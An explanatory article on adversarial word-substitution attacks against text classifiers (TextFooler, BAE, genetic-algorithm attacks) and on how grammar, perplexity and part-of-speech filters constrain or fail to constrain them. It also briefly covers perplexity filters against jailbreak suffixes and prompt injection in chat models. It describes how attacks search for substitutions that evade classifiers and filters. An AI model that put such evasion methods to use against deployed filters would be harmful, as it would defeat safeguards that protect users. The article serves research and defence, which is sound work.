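# Automatic Grammaticality and Fluency Filters for Adversarial Text

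## What the filters test and where they are applied

Adversarial text is input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, even though the alteration should leave the right answer unchanged. The usual target is a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Many automatically generated alterations are bad English, so researchers add filters that reject altered texts that look ungrammatical or unnatural. Since 2023, researchers have also tried using the same kind of filter to block hostile input to chat models.

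*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a collection of film reviews. An attack program named TextFooler changed "A grating, emaciated flick." to "A grates, lanky flick.", which changed the classifier's verdict. LanguageTool, an open-source, rule-based grammar checker, could have rejected the new version because it has a rule against "a" before a plural word. A language model, which estimates how probable each word is after the words before it, would very likely give "grates" a low probability in that position. TextFooler's own part-of-speech check, which compares the grammatical class of the new word with that of the old one, let the sentence through. "Lanky flick" breaks no rule of grammar, though few reviewers would write it. A scorer trained on the ratings of human readers would be better suited to catching it.

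### The loop of a word-substitution attack

TextFooler attacks a classifier by replacing words in a text one at a time, usually with supposed synonyms, until the classifier's output changes. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Is BERT Really Robust?* for attackers who can only submit texts and read back a label with a confidence score. The program ranks the words, proposes replacements, tests them against constraints and queries the classifier.

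To rank the words, it deletes each one in turn and records how far the classifier's score for the correct label falls. Words whose deletion changes the score most come first. It excludes function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

The program then collects up to 50 candidate replacements for the top-ranked word from a table of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place related words close together. Few of these candidates are true synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took words that TextFooler had changed in news items and sorted the 30 nearest candidates for each. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense the sentence needed, about one was a synonym in another sense, and 27 were neither synonyms, antonyms nor other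 forms of the same word. These categories came from the lexical database WordNet, which omits some decent near-synonyms, so the number of suitable candidates is probably somewhat higher. Replacements taken from WordNet can also be unsuitable. It lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", which works for a travel agent's advice but not in a review that reads "I highly recommend it".

With proposals of this quality, the readability of the result depends heavily on the constraints applied next, which are yes-or-no tests that a candidate change must pass during the search. TextFooler has two main constraints. The new word must have the same part of speech as the old one, and the new sentence must be close enough to the old one when a sentence encoder turns both into vectors.

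The classifier labels each version that passes the filters. If any are mislabeled, the program picks the mislabeled version closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the right label and moves to the next word. Jin and colleagues tested this on BERT, a widely used language model that they had trained to classify film reviews of about 20 words. The program queried the classifier 166 times per review on average, changed 16.7% of the words, and cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%.

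Other attacks use the same design with different parts. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library that rebuilds 16 published attacks from interchangeable components. Its grammatical constraints fairly represent those in use at the time: a cap on the number of new errors that LanguageTool finds, a part-of-speech match, and several language models that screen out words unlikely in their context. The genetic-algorithm attack of Alzantot and colleagues (2018) uses a language model, but the library's version of PWWS, which draws its synonyms from WordNet, has no grammatical constraint beyond the ban on replacing function words.

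### What a filter could be testing

"Ungrammatical or unnatural" covers several properties, and a text can have one without another.

Grammaticality is conformity of a sentence to the rules of the language. Many linguists treat it as a yes-or-no matter, and nobody can observe it directly. Researchers can instead measure acceptability, which is how natural speakers find a sentence and is usually rated on a scale. Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, had crowd workers rate 250 sentences from "bad" (1) to "good" (4). Fifty came from Wikipedia, and the rest were versions of those fifty that had been machine-translated into another language and back. When raters read a few sentences of context first, the worst sentences gained 0.45 points on average and the best lost 0.08. The grammar had not changed, so the ratings must have reflected something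 else as well. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) lists plausibility, truth and ease of picturing the scene among the other influences. It also reports that simple classifiers trained to predict grammaticality from a language model's internal states pick up some of these influences, though grammar is still the dominant signal.

Noam Chomsky's 1957 sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is the standard example of the gap between grammaticality and naturalness. It breaks no rule of English syntax, but anyone rating naturalness would still mark it down for being nonsense.

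Engineers use "fluency" to mean how easily a text reads as something a competent writer would produce. "Gargantuan character interaction", which TextFooler made out of "Great character interaction", is grammatical but not fluent. Researchers do not distinguish these terms consistently. Jin and colleagues define fluent text as looking "natural and grammatical", and *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) notes that researchers ask speakers for grammaticality judgments and acceptability judgments interchangeably. A claim that an attack "preserves grammaticality" may therefore rest on any of several measurements.

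Suspicion is a reader's belief that a computer altered the text, and it depends on what the reader expects to see. Morris and colleagues give a version of Shakespeare's line that begins "Am I gonna compare thee", which is easy to read but suspicious because Shakespeare never used "gonna". *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) gives an example of the reverse, in which an attack misspells "graced" as "gaced". Readers may not find this suspicious, because people make typing errors too. In another of the paper's examples, the attack changed "a formula family tearjerker" to "a formula families tearjerker", along with some other changes. Five of ten judges thought a computer had altered the changed sentence, and five of ten thought the same of the original. Ten judges is a small sample, but their votes show that a grammatical error does not always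 make readers more suspicious.

Whether readers' suspicion matters depends on the attacker's purpose. A fake review or phishing email has to get past a program and then convince a person. Someone who slips an insult past an offensive-language filter only needs readers to understand it, and may not care that the spelling is strange.

Grammar and fluency filters do not test whether a change preserves meaning. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" changes the meaning, but the new sentence is still grammatical and fluent, so it passes both filters. Attacks therefore pair these filters with a similarity test. Adversarial text must preserve the relevant meaning because a classifier that changes its label has made no error if the edit turned a favourable review into an unfavourable one.

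### Perplexity

The score that recurs most often in this literature is perplexity. A language model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a probability in light of the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For a text *W* of *n* tokens, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) writes it as

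$$\mathrm{PPL}(W) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

where $w_{<i}$ stands for everything before token *i*.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25. The natural logarithms are −1.61, −2.30, −0.69 and −1.39, which add up to −5.99. Dividing by four and reversing the sign gives 1.50, and the text's perplexity is the exponential of 1.50, or about 4.5. Loosely, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens.

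Now let an attack replace the third word with one to which the model gives a probability of only 0.001. The logarithm of that probability is −6.91, the sum becomes −12.21, the average 3.05, and the perplexity about 21. One odd word has multiplied the score almost by five. (In practice the fourth probability would move as well, since the model computes it from the words before.)

A high perplexity means that the model assigned the text a low probability, and bad grammar is only one possible reason. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three values computed with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. "This film is good" scores 136.60, "This film is bad" 237.38, and "This film is goodd" 1044.97. Reversing the meaning raises the perplexity far less than a harmless typing error does. Even the ordinary first sentence scores above 100,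 so a perplexity means little until one knows what harmless texts of the same length and kind score.

Perplexity does not rank sentences by grammaticality. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 gives the grammatical sentence "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". They attribute this to the fact that a sentence's probability depends on how likely people are to express its message as well as on its form, and people write mostly about one moon. They conclude that comparing probabilities is informative when two sentences carry nearly the same message and differ by a single error. They do not expect any threshold to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well when the sentences are unrelated.

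Perplexity also depends on the model used to compute it. According to *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, attackers usually compute it with the model they are attacking, while defenders more often use one strong model for everything. The same text can therefore have a low perplexity in the attacker's results and a higher one in the defender's filter.

### Three uses of the same score

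A grammar checker or a perplexity threshold can serve as a constraint inside the attack, as a quality measure that researchers report afterwards, or as a defence that runs on incoming text. The same program may be used in all three settings, but different parties benefit from its mistakes in each.

Constraints inside an attack determine which texts the search can consider. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines an attack's search space as the altered texts that the available replacements can produce and the constraints admit. A loose constraint enlarges this space, so the attack succeeds more often, partly with ungrammatical sentences like "A grates, lanky flick", and its designers get the credit. Morris and colleagues traced TextFooler's advantage over an earlier attack to lenient constraints rather than a better search. A constraint that is too strict rejects good substitutes. The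 classifier then seems more robust than it is, which makes its builders look good and gives its users false confidence, since a real attacker does not have to apply the filter.

When the score is used to measure quality, it does not change the text but goes into a table of results, where an error favours one kind of attack over another. Perplexity penalises attacks that misspell words, even where a reader would easily correct the misspelling, and favours attacks that swap in common words with the wrong meaning. Tonni and colleagues point out that constraints and evaluations often draw on automatic metrics. Using the same tool for both can hide errors. If an attack discards every candidate in which LanguageTool finds a new error, a later LanguageTool count of new errors must be zero, even if the text contains mistakes the program cannot detect. Only an independent check, such as human ratings,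 can reveal those mistakes.

An attacker can check whether a change introduced an error, or whether the new word has the same part of speech as the old one, but a defender sees only the altered text. That rules out the part-of-speech match and leaves the defender comparing unrelated texts, which Hu and colleagues expect to work poorly. Perplexity thresholds are still reasonable against attacks that look nothing like language. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tests them on jailbreak suffixes, strings that an optimisation program finds and appends to a harmful request so that a chat model complies. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the same test for the untrusted part of a model's input, such as a retrieved email, and says it should work only against text that people cannot make sense of.

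This filter can miss an attack, which directly benefits the attacker, or reject harmless text, which means an ordinary user's request is refused. A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it rejects. Because most incoming text is harmless, even a low rate can mean many refused requests. If one message in a thousand is an attack and the false positive rate is 1%, the filter rejects about ten harmless messages for every attack it could catch.

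## Language-model limits on word substitutions

An attack program has the original text, which a defender lacks, so it can measure how much a replacement lowers the text's probability. Four attacks published between 2018 and 2021 use a language model to keep their output readable, each with a different rule.

Most of these rules use log-probabilities, measured in nats (natural-log units). When a text's log-probability falls by 1 nat, the text becomes about 2.7 times less probable. A drop of 2 nats makes it about 7.4 times less probable, and a drop of 5 nats about 148 times.

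### Keeping the best candidates

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the altered texts that come closest to fooling the classifier and combines them to produce new ones. To alter a text, the program picks a random word and finds up to eight of its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in a word-embedding space. A language model trained on Google's One Billion Word corpus then scores each candidate in context. The program keeps the four highest-scoring candidates and inserts the one that most raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

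This rule keeps the four best candidates and removes the rest. It has no threshold, so it can remove good substitutions and keep bad ones. If a word has only four neighbours within the distance limit, all four survive and the language model has no effect. The code in TextAttack's *Google 1-Billion Words Language Model*, which reimplements this filter, never compares the candidates with the word they would replace. It ranks them only against each other, so a candidate tested alone always passes.

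The context is also very short. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) reports that the model was so slow that Alzantot and colleagues could give it only one word on either side. TextAttack uses only the preceding word. In "Viewers of this film enjoy the jokes", an attack could replace "enjoy" with "enjoys", a near neighbour in the embeddings that these attacks use. A model given only "film" may well rank "enjoys" above the correct plural forms, because "film enjoys" is a natural sequence when "film" is the subject.

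Jia and colleagues describe this filter as a limit on how far the text's log-likelihood may fall, while Alzantot and colleagues describe only a ranking. TextAttack's summary of its attacks lists the constraint as "Language Model perplexity", but the code does not compute perplexity.

### Bounding the change in the whole text

Kuleshov and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, compare the altered text *x′* with the original *x* and require

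$$\left|\log P(x') - \log P(x)\right| < \gamma_2$$

where *P* is the probability of the complete text and the limit $\gamma_2$ is 2 nats. They chose their settings by hand, looking for a reasonable balance between strong attacks and coherent text. The probabilities come from a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. They trained one for each task on that task's own data, so that *P* reflects how much a text resembles, say, a restaurant review.

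The limit applies to the absolute value of the difference, so a replacement fails if it makes the text either much less or much more probable. This is meant to preserve the text's level of correctness, so a review in bad English should stay in equally bad English. For spam, Kuleshov and colleagues removed the limit because the messages were often so malformed that the language model was no longer useful.

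In theory this rule is strict, because all the replacements share one limit. The attack typically changes 10–30% of the words. If it changes 20 words of a 100-word review, their combined effect must stay within 2 nats, an average of 0.1 nat per word. Yet the published outputs include "never until has an fbi director" (for "never before has"), "isis petition responsibility for shooting" (for "claim responsibility") and "two dorky dishes" (for "two tasteless dishes").

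Part of the explanation may be that gains in log-probability offset losses. If one replacement raises the log-probability by 1.5 nats, a later one can lower it by 3 and leave the total only 1.5 below the original. The trigram model is probably another reason. It was trained on about 5,300 news articles, and most three-word sequences in a new article will not have occurred in them. A model of this kind gives low probabilities to many correct sequences, so the probability it gives an incorrect one may be only slightly lower.

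### Bounding each word separately

Jia and colleagues wanted to train classifiers that provably withstand every combination of allowed replacements. A typical film review in their data has about 10³¹ such combinations. In the attack of Alzantot and colleagues, each replacement changes the context in which the program judges the next one, so the set of permitted texts depends on the order of the edits. Jia and colleagues instead fix the permitted replacements for every word in advance, using the original text. Let *s*(*w*) be the log-probability of a short window of the original text with the word *w* in the middle position. A candidate *c* may replace the original word *o* if

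$$s(c) \ge s(o) - \delta$$

The window extends six words in each direction, and the allowance *δ* is 5 nats. The limit is one-sided, so a replacement that makes the window more probable always passes. The scores come from a recurrent neural network language model, which reads text one word at a time and was fast enough to handle the longer context.

An allowance of 5 nats lets through some plain errors. For example, the attack changed "The three leads were all good actors" to "The three leads was all good actors". Fixing the lists in advance can let through more errors, because the language model never scores two replacements together. "Made a decision" can become "took a decision" or "made a choice", which are both good English, but the two changes together give the unidiomatic "took a choice". Something similar may have happened when the attack turned "I can't wait till this comes out on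 DVD" into "I couldn't wait unless this comes out on DVD".

The limit also applies to each word separately. Twenty replacements can each lower the log-probability by up to 5 nats, for a total of about 100 if their effects add up, whereas Kuleshov and colleagues allow a net change of 2.

The TextAttack library uses a per-word rule of this kind as its general language-model constraint. It rejects a change if the new word's log-probability is lower than the old word's by the limit or more. The library's version of the Jia attack keeps the six-word window and the limit of 5. Its version of the Kuleshov attack replaces the paper's two-sided trigram bound on the whole text with a one-sided GPT-2 limit of 2 nats on each changed word. The drops from twenty changes could therefore add up to almost 40 nats, so results from this version are weak evidence about the original bound.

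The TextAttack code for GPT-2 has other gaps. It scores the new word using only the text before it. "She was interested in chess" can become "She was fascinated in chess", because "fascinated" is reasonable after "She was" and the error appears only at "in". If GPT-2 splits the new word into several tokens, the code scores only the first, so a rare word may pass because it begins with a common token. Any replacement for the first word of a text passes, because no text precedes it.

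### Adding a penalty to the attack's objective

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, reject nothing. Their attack has access to the classifier's internals and adjusts the text to minimise a sum of three terms:

$$\text{loss} = \ell_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{lm}} \cdot \mathrm{NLL} + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \cdot \rho$$

The first term falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer. NLL (negative log-likelihood) is the log-probability of the altered text with the sign reversed, and $\rho$ measures how far the meaning has moved from the original. The two weights set how much fluency and similarity matter relative to fooling the classifier.

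Because the terms are added together, a large gain in one can offset a loss in another. The optimisation may therefore keep a very odd word if it misleads the classifier enough. The first term limits this somewhat because it drops to zero once the classifier is wrong by a chosen margin, and from then on the optimisation can improve only fluency and similarity. When the attack finally draws complete texts, it checks whether each one fools the classifier but does not test fluency again.

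The language model must split text into the same tokens as the classifier, so GPT-2 provides the penalty only when the classifier is also built on GPT-2. For attacks on BERT, Guo and colleagues trained a separate left-to-right model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The penalty depends only on the altered text. Replacing an unusual but exact word with a predictable one lowers the NLL, and only the similarity term discourages the substitution.

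| Attack | Language model | Text scored | Rule | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | Google One Billion Word model | The candidate and its nearest words | Keep the best 4 of up to 8 | The other candidates |
| Kuleshov and colleagues | Trigram model trained on the task's data | Whole text | Change of less than 2 nats in either direction | The original text |
| Jia and colleagues | Recurrent network | Six words on each side | Fall of at most 5 nats per replacement | The original window |
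| Guo and colleagues | Left-to-right model with the classifier's tokens | Whole text | Weighted penalty without a cut-off | None |

### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold rejects every text whose perplexity exceeds a fixed number. None of the four attacks uses one, which is sensible because a limit of 100 with GPT-2 would reject even the unaltered sentence "This film is good". A relative threshold compares the altered text's perplexity with the original's. This is closer to the comparison Hu and colleagues consider informative, between two sentences with nearly the same message. But the messages differ when the replacement word means something else, and Chiang and Lee found that candidates taken from word embeddings usually do.

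A relative limit on single words is also strictest where the original word was predictable and most lenient where it was surprising, as with a name, a technical term or a typing error. If the limit is 2 nats and the original word had a probability of 0.5 in its context, a replacement needs a probability above 0.068. The other words have a total probability of 0.5, so at most seven of them can qualify. If the original word had a probability of one in a million, a replacement needs only about one in seven million, and a great many unsuitable words may reach that.

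### How length dilutes perplexity

Perplexity averages over tokens, so the effect of one bad word depends on how many others surround it. Let a text have *n* tokens, and let a replacement make one of them *k* times less likely while the rest keep their probabilities. The sum of the log-probabilities falls by log *k*, and the new perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}' = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i - \log k\right)\right) = \mathrm{PPL}\cdot k^{1/n}$$

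For a token that becomes 1,000 times less likely, the multiplier is $1000^{1/n}$:

| Tokens in the text | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 1.41 |
| 50 | 1.15 |
| 200 | 1.035 |

Replacing a word with one that is 1,000 times less likely adds 6.9 nats to a text's negative log-likelihood. This doubles the perplexity of a 10-token sentence but raises that of a 200-token review by only 3.5%. If an attack may raise perplexity by no more than half, its substitutions can add a total of about 4 nats to the sentence, so a single such word breaks the limit. They can add 81 nats to the review, which is enough for eleven such words.

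If an attack changes a fixed share of the words, perplexity rises by the same factor whatever the text's length. For example, making one token in ten 1,000 times less likely doubles perplexity. Dilution by unchanged words therefore matters most for attacks that need only a few changes in a long text.

A limit on the total log-probability avoids this dilution because it does not divide by *n*. Kuleshov and colleagues set a limit of 2 nats, which rules out replacing a word with one that is 1,000 times less likely in a text of any length, unless other changes make up for it. However, a long text gets no larger allowance than a short one, even though it needs more replacements to alter the same share of its words. The penalty of Guo and colleagues is also a sum, so one unlikely token adds the same amount in a long text as in a short one.

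Local scoring, which uses only a window of text around each replacement, also prevents a bad word from being hidden by the average. For a single replacement in a left-to-right model, a window gives nearly the same difference in log-probability as the whole text, because the words before the replacement keep their probabilities and those far after it usually change little. The two methods differ when there are several replacements. A whole-text limit adds up their effects, including any that cancel out, while a local limit judges each separately and does not limit the total. A window also misses conflicts with text outside it. One word of context was too little to catch the error in "Viewers of this film enjoys". Six words would have been enough, but would still miss a contradiction with an earlier paragraph.

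### A correct word rejected and a wrong one accepted

Kuleshov and colleagues attacked a review that complained that the meat in a curry was "chewy". Their attack changed the word to "succulent", which turns the complaint into praise. A simpler sentence with invented probabilities shows how a language-model limit can favor such a change over a correct one.

The original is "The meat was chewy", and the candidates are "leathery" and "tender". "Leathery" keeps the complaint but is rare in this position. "Tender" is common and says the opposite. Suppose that after "The meat was" a language model gives these probabilities:

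| Word | Probability | Change in log-probability | Limit of 2 nats | Limit of 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chewy (original) | 0.004 | – | – | – |
| leathery | 0.0002 | −3.0 | rejected | accepted |
| tender | 0.02 | +1.6 | accepted | accepted |

"Leathery" is 20 times less likely than "chewy", a drop of 3.0 nats (the natural logarithm of 20), so it fails the stricter limit. "Tender" is five times more likely than "chewy", a gain of 1.6 nats, so it passes and would pass even a two-sided limit of 2 nats. Raising the limit to 5 nats lets the correct word, "leathery", back in, but no one-sided limit can exclude the wrong word, "tender", because it makes the sentence more probable.

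"Leathery" is penalized partly because it is rare in any context, and a score that corrects for word frequency would reduce that part of the penalty. The correction would not help with "tender", which is fluent in a description of meat, so only the similarity constraint can stop that substitution. Word embeddings are a weak safeguard because words used in the same contexts tend to lie close together, even when they are opposites. The attacks of Alzantot, Kuleshov and Jia use embeddings adjusted to push antonyms apart, but "succulent" still replaced "chewy".

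### Candidates from a masked language model

BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, three attacks from 2020, use a language model at an earlier stage, to generate candidate words. They use a masked language model, which learns to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Given "The meat was [blank] and I sent it back", the model assigns probabilities to words that could fill the blank, and the attack tries the most likely ones.

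The proposal step therefore already filters for fluency, since a word that does not fit the slot rarely reaches the top of the list. Using context on both sides also helps with errors that a left-to-right score misses. For example, a model that takes the following words "in chess" into account can rank "fascinated" below "interested". The attack still has to check whether the proposed words resemble the original, whereas embedding neighbours already resemble it and have to be checked for fit.

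A substitute that the model ranks highly can still change the meaning. If the attack hides the original word, the model predicts a replacement from the context alone, and for "The meat was [blank]" it may well rank "tender" first, whatever the original word was. Guo and colleagues ran BERT-Attack, BAE and TextFooler, which uses embedding neighbours, against a BERT classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They measured similarity to the original text with a sentence encoder, on which identical texts score 1. When the attacks altered the second sentence, BERT-Attack's output scored 0.55, TextFooler's 0.57 and BAE's 0.88. BERT-Attack and BAE both use a masked model, so the gap between them must come from other parts of their design. BAE's closer texts also fooled the classifier less often, leaving it with 25.4% accuracy, compared with 7.9% for BERT-Attack.

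The list also doesn't guarantee fluency. If an attack takes a fixed number of candidates, it includes words that don't fit wherever only two or three do, a weakness it shares with Alzantot's ranking. The attack then chooses candidates by their effect on the classifier, regardless of their rank in the list. Each probability also applies to only one slot in a particular context. When an attack draws up lists for several slots from the original text and combines entries from them, it can produce a phrase the model never scored, such as "took a choice". When it fills the slots in turn, a poor choice becomes part of the context for the next slot.

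### How much the language model contributes

Running the same attack with and without its language-model rule, with everything else fixed, would directly test how the rule affects the success rate and the quality of the texts. Neither Alzantot and colleagues nor Kuleshov and colleagues report such a test, and the main results of Jia and colleagues all come from attacks with the rule in place.

The comparisons in these papers concern the search. Alzantot and colleagues compared their attack on film reviews with a simpler version that makes greedy changes one at a time through the same filter. The full attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and the greedy one on 52%. Kuleshov and colleagues replaced their search with random choices among the permitted changes. On restaurant reviews, one of their neural classifiers was 95.3% accurate on unaltered text, 94.5% under random changes and 24.0% under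 the full attack. Both results show how much the choice among permitted texts matters, but they don't measure what the filter removed.

Kuleshov and colleagues dropped the limit for spam, which allows an unplanned comparison. If the limit had been weakening the attack, spam should have been the easiest target. But the same type of classifier kept 39.8% accuracy on attacked spam, compared with 24.0% on restaurant reviews and 37.0% on news, where the limit applied. Human ratings of writing quality did not fall for spam, even without the limit. However, spam differs from reviews and news in ways that could hide the limit's effect. Before the attack, the classifiers were already more accurate on spam, and its English was often broken.

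Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints on meaning and grammar together, and attack success rates fell by more than 70 percentage points. The drop therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a language-model limit.

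## Part-of-speech checks

A part-of-speech check is cruder than a language-model limit because it uses only a word's grammatical class, not its probability. It also takes little compute, and TextFooler runs it before the sentence-similarity test.

The classes come from a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels every word in a text as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. Most taggers learn to do this from text that people have labelled. Many English words belong to more than one class, so the tagger also uses the neighbouring words. For example, "play" is a verb in "The actors play their parts" and a noun in "The play was dull".

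To check a candidate, the attack tags the original text and records the label of the word it is about to replace. It then substitutes the candidate, tags the text again and discards the candidate if the two labels differ.

Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler changed "A man with headphones is biking" to "A man with headphones is motorcycle". "Biking" is a verb here and "motorcycle" is a noun, so the part-of-speech check should have rejected the change. They note that "biking" can also be a noun, which suggests that the tagger mislabelled it. A simpler explanation is that the check in TextFooler's code allows nouns and verbs to replace each other.

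### The rules in use

The released code accepts a candidate if its label matches the original word's, or if each word is a noun or a verb. "Motorcycle" can therefore replace "biking" even when the tagger labels both correctly. The paper mentions only the matching rule. When a GitHub user asked about the exception, a developer replied that there had been no time to design a finer rule. A strict match would also have rejected some good replacements, because the "-ing" form of a verb can act as a noun. In "The performance was superb", "acting" is a reasonable substitute for "performance", but a tagger might label it a verb.

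The exception also allows much worse substitutions. In one TextFooler output that Tonni and colleagues reproduce, "a wide supply of effective sight gags" became "a wholesale affords of actionable viewpoint gags", with the verb form "affords" replacing the noun "supply". Six of ten judges thought a computer had altered the sentence, compared with two of ten for the original, though the attack had changed several other words too.

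*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), an earlier attack that mainly changes single characters, has a stricter rule in its word-level version. The original word and its replacement must have the same part of speech, and the similarity between their embeddings must be more than 0.8. The attack also cannot replace function words or swap one form of a word for another, such as "compare" for "compares". Under these conditions, it produced only 41 successful examples with one or two changes, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. *HotFlip* does not report how many candidates each condition removed. The attack in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) also requires the parts of speech to match, and accepts only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as replacements.

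BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), an attack that takes its candidate words from a masked language model, can insert words as well as replace them. It applies the part-of-speech check only to replacements, since an inserted word has no original to match. One of its insertion-only outputs reads "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", where the added noun "platform" makes little sense.

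The TextAttack library adapted its check from TextFooler's and kept the noun-verb exception as the default. Its versions of TextFooler and BAE both use the exception, although Garg and Ramakrishnan describe BAE's check as a plain part-of-speech match. BAE results from the library may therefore include substitutions that the published rule forbids.

| Attack or library | Words checked | Tagger | Noun-verb exchange |
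|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, word level | Replacements | Not named | Not mentioned |
| TextFooler | Replacements | spaCy, according to the paper | Allowed in the code |
| BAE | Replacements, but not insertions | Not named | Not mentioned in the paper, allowed in TextAttack's version |
| TextAttack's default check | Replacements | NLTK, with Flair and Stanza as options | Allowed |

TextAttack tags only the replacement, with up to four words before it and three after it. By default these neighbours come from the original text, even if the attack has already replaced some of them, so the tagger doesn't have to process a sentence full of odd substitutions. However, as with the fixed lists of Jia and colleagues, the check never tests two replacements together.

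### Coarse and fine tags

Taggers can divide words into a few broad classes or many narrow ones. Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags* lists 17 coarse tags, such as NOUN, VERB and ADJ, and records other grammatical properties as separate features. The usual fine tags for English come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-labelled text. They divide verbs by form, with VB for the base form ("compare"), VBZ for the third person singular ("compares"), VBD for the past tense and VBG for the "-ing" form. They also separate singular nouns (NN) from plural ones (NNS). NLTK, the Python toolkit that TextAttack uses by default, can convert fine tags to coarse ones, so that VB and VBD both become VERB (*Hands-On Natural Language Processing with Python*).

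This conversion discards the information needed to catch a common error. Morris and colleagues found "i can't compares friday after next to them" among the altered reviews they examined. English requires the base form after "can't", so replacing "compare" with "compares" makes the sentence ungrammatical. A coarse check accepts the change because both words are verbs, but a fine check rejects it because their tags differ (VB and VBZ).

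*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) tests the same attack with coarse and fine tags. In "she may not be real, but the laughs are", the attack replaced "laughs" with "kidding" when it used coarse tags. With fine tags, it used "chuckles", which is also a plural noun.

The table below shows how the two kinds of check would treat various changes, assuming that the tagger makes no mistakes and the attack does not allow nouns and verbs to replace each other. The "advice" example is invented; the others are taken from or based on published attack outputs.

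| Change | Fine tags | Coarse check | Fine check |
|---|---|---|---|
| is biking → is motorcycle | VBG → NN | Rejects | Rejects |
| can't compare → can't compares | VB → VBZ | Accepts | Rejects |
| want to know → want to knew | VB → VBD | Accepts | Rejects |
| animated faces are → animated face are | NNS → NN | Accepts | Rejects |
| the three leads were → the three leads was | VBD → VBD | Accepts | Accepts |
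| much advice → much suggestion | NN → NN | Accepts | Accepts |
| a roaring success → a roaring attainment | NN → NN | Accepts | Accepts |
| a cheap popcorn comedy → a miserly popcorn comedy | JJ → JJ (adjectives) | Accepts | Accepts |
| Skip the film → Skip the films | NN → NNS | Accepts | Rejects |

Fine tags catch most tense and agreement errors, but they miss "the three leads was" because "was" and "were" share the past-tense tag VBD. They can also miss countability errors, because the tag NN covers both nouns that have a plural, like "suggestion", and nouns that normally don't, like "advice".

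Neither kind of tag records which words usually go together or which sense a word has. "Attainment" and "success" are both nouns, but English speakers say "a roaring success", not "a roaring attainment". "Miserly" and "cheap" are adjectives that can both describe a person who hates spending money, but only "cheap" can describe a film. Jin and colleagues give a similar example, in which "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". A check on fine tags would catch the missing "-s" but would accept "testifies", which is also wrong here.

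A check that uses fine tags can reject grammatical sentences, as the last row of the table shows. Morris and colleagues obtained "Skip the films and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" from an attack with much stricter constraints than TextFooler's. The sentence is grammatical, but a fine check would reject it because a singular noun has become the plural "films". Nothing else in the sentence depends on that noun's number, but the check cannot detect this.

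HotFlip's ban on swapping forms of the same word would stop "compare" from becoming "compares" even without fine-grained tags, but it would not stop "can't compare" from becoming "can't equates", since "equates" is a form of a different word.

### How often the wrong form is the problem

Work by Morris and colleagues suggests that coarse tags miss many errors. They ran a grammar checker on 3,115 texts altered by TextFooler or by the genetic-algorithm attack of Alzantot and colleagues, and listed seven kinds of error that were far more common than in the original texts. Five involve a word in the wrong form, such as "compares" after "can't", "does" after "they" or a plural after "a". These errors rose from 57 in the originals to 935 in the altered texts. The other two kinds involve a word of the wrong class, as in "it game" and "we can appreciative it", and rose from 10 to 119.

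So almost nine in ten of the listed errors are of a kind that a coarse check would generally accept even if the tagger were perfect. The split is approximate. For example, "a grates, lanky flick" is counted as a plural after "a", but "grates" replaced the adjective "grating", so the part of speech is arguably wrong too. The counts also combine TextFooler's errors with those of the genetic-algorithm attack, which has no part-of-speech check, so they show which errors word substitution tends to cause but not how often TextFooler's check fails.

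### When the tagger is wrong

Taggers learn mostly from text that people wrote, in which a word's class normally suits its position. When an attack puts an adjective where only a noun fits, the word itself points to one label and its neighbours point to another. If the tagger relies more on the neighbours, it labels the adjective as a noun, and the check misses the error.

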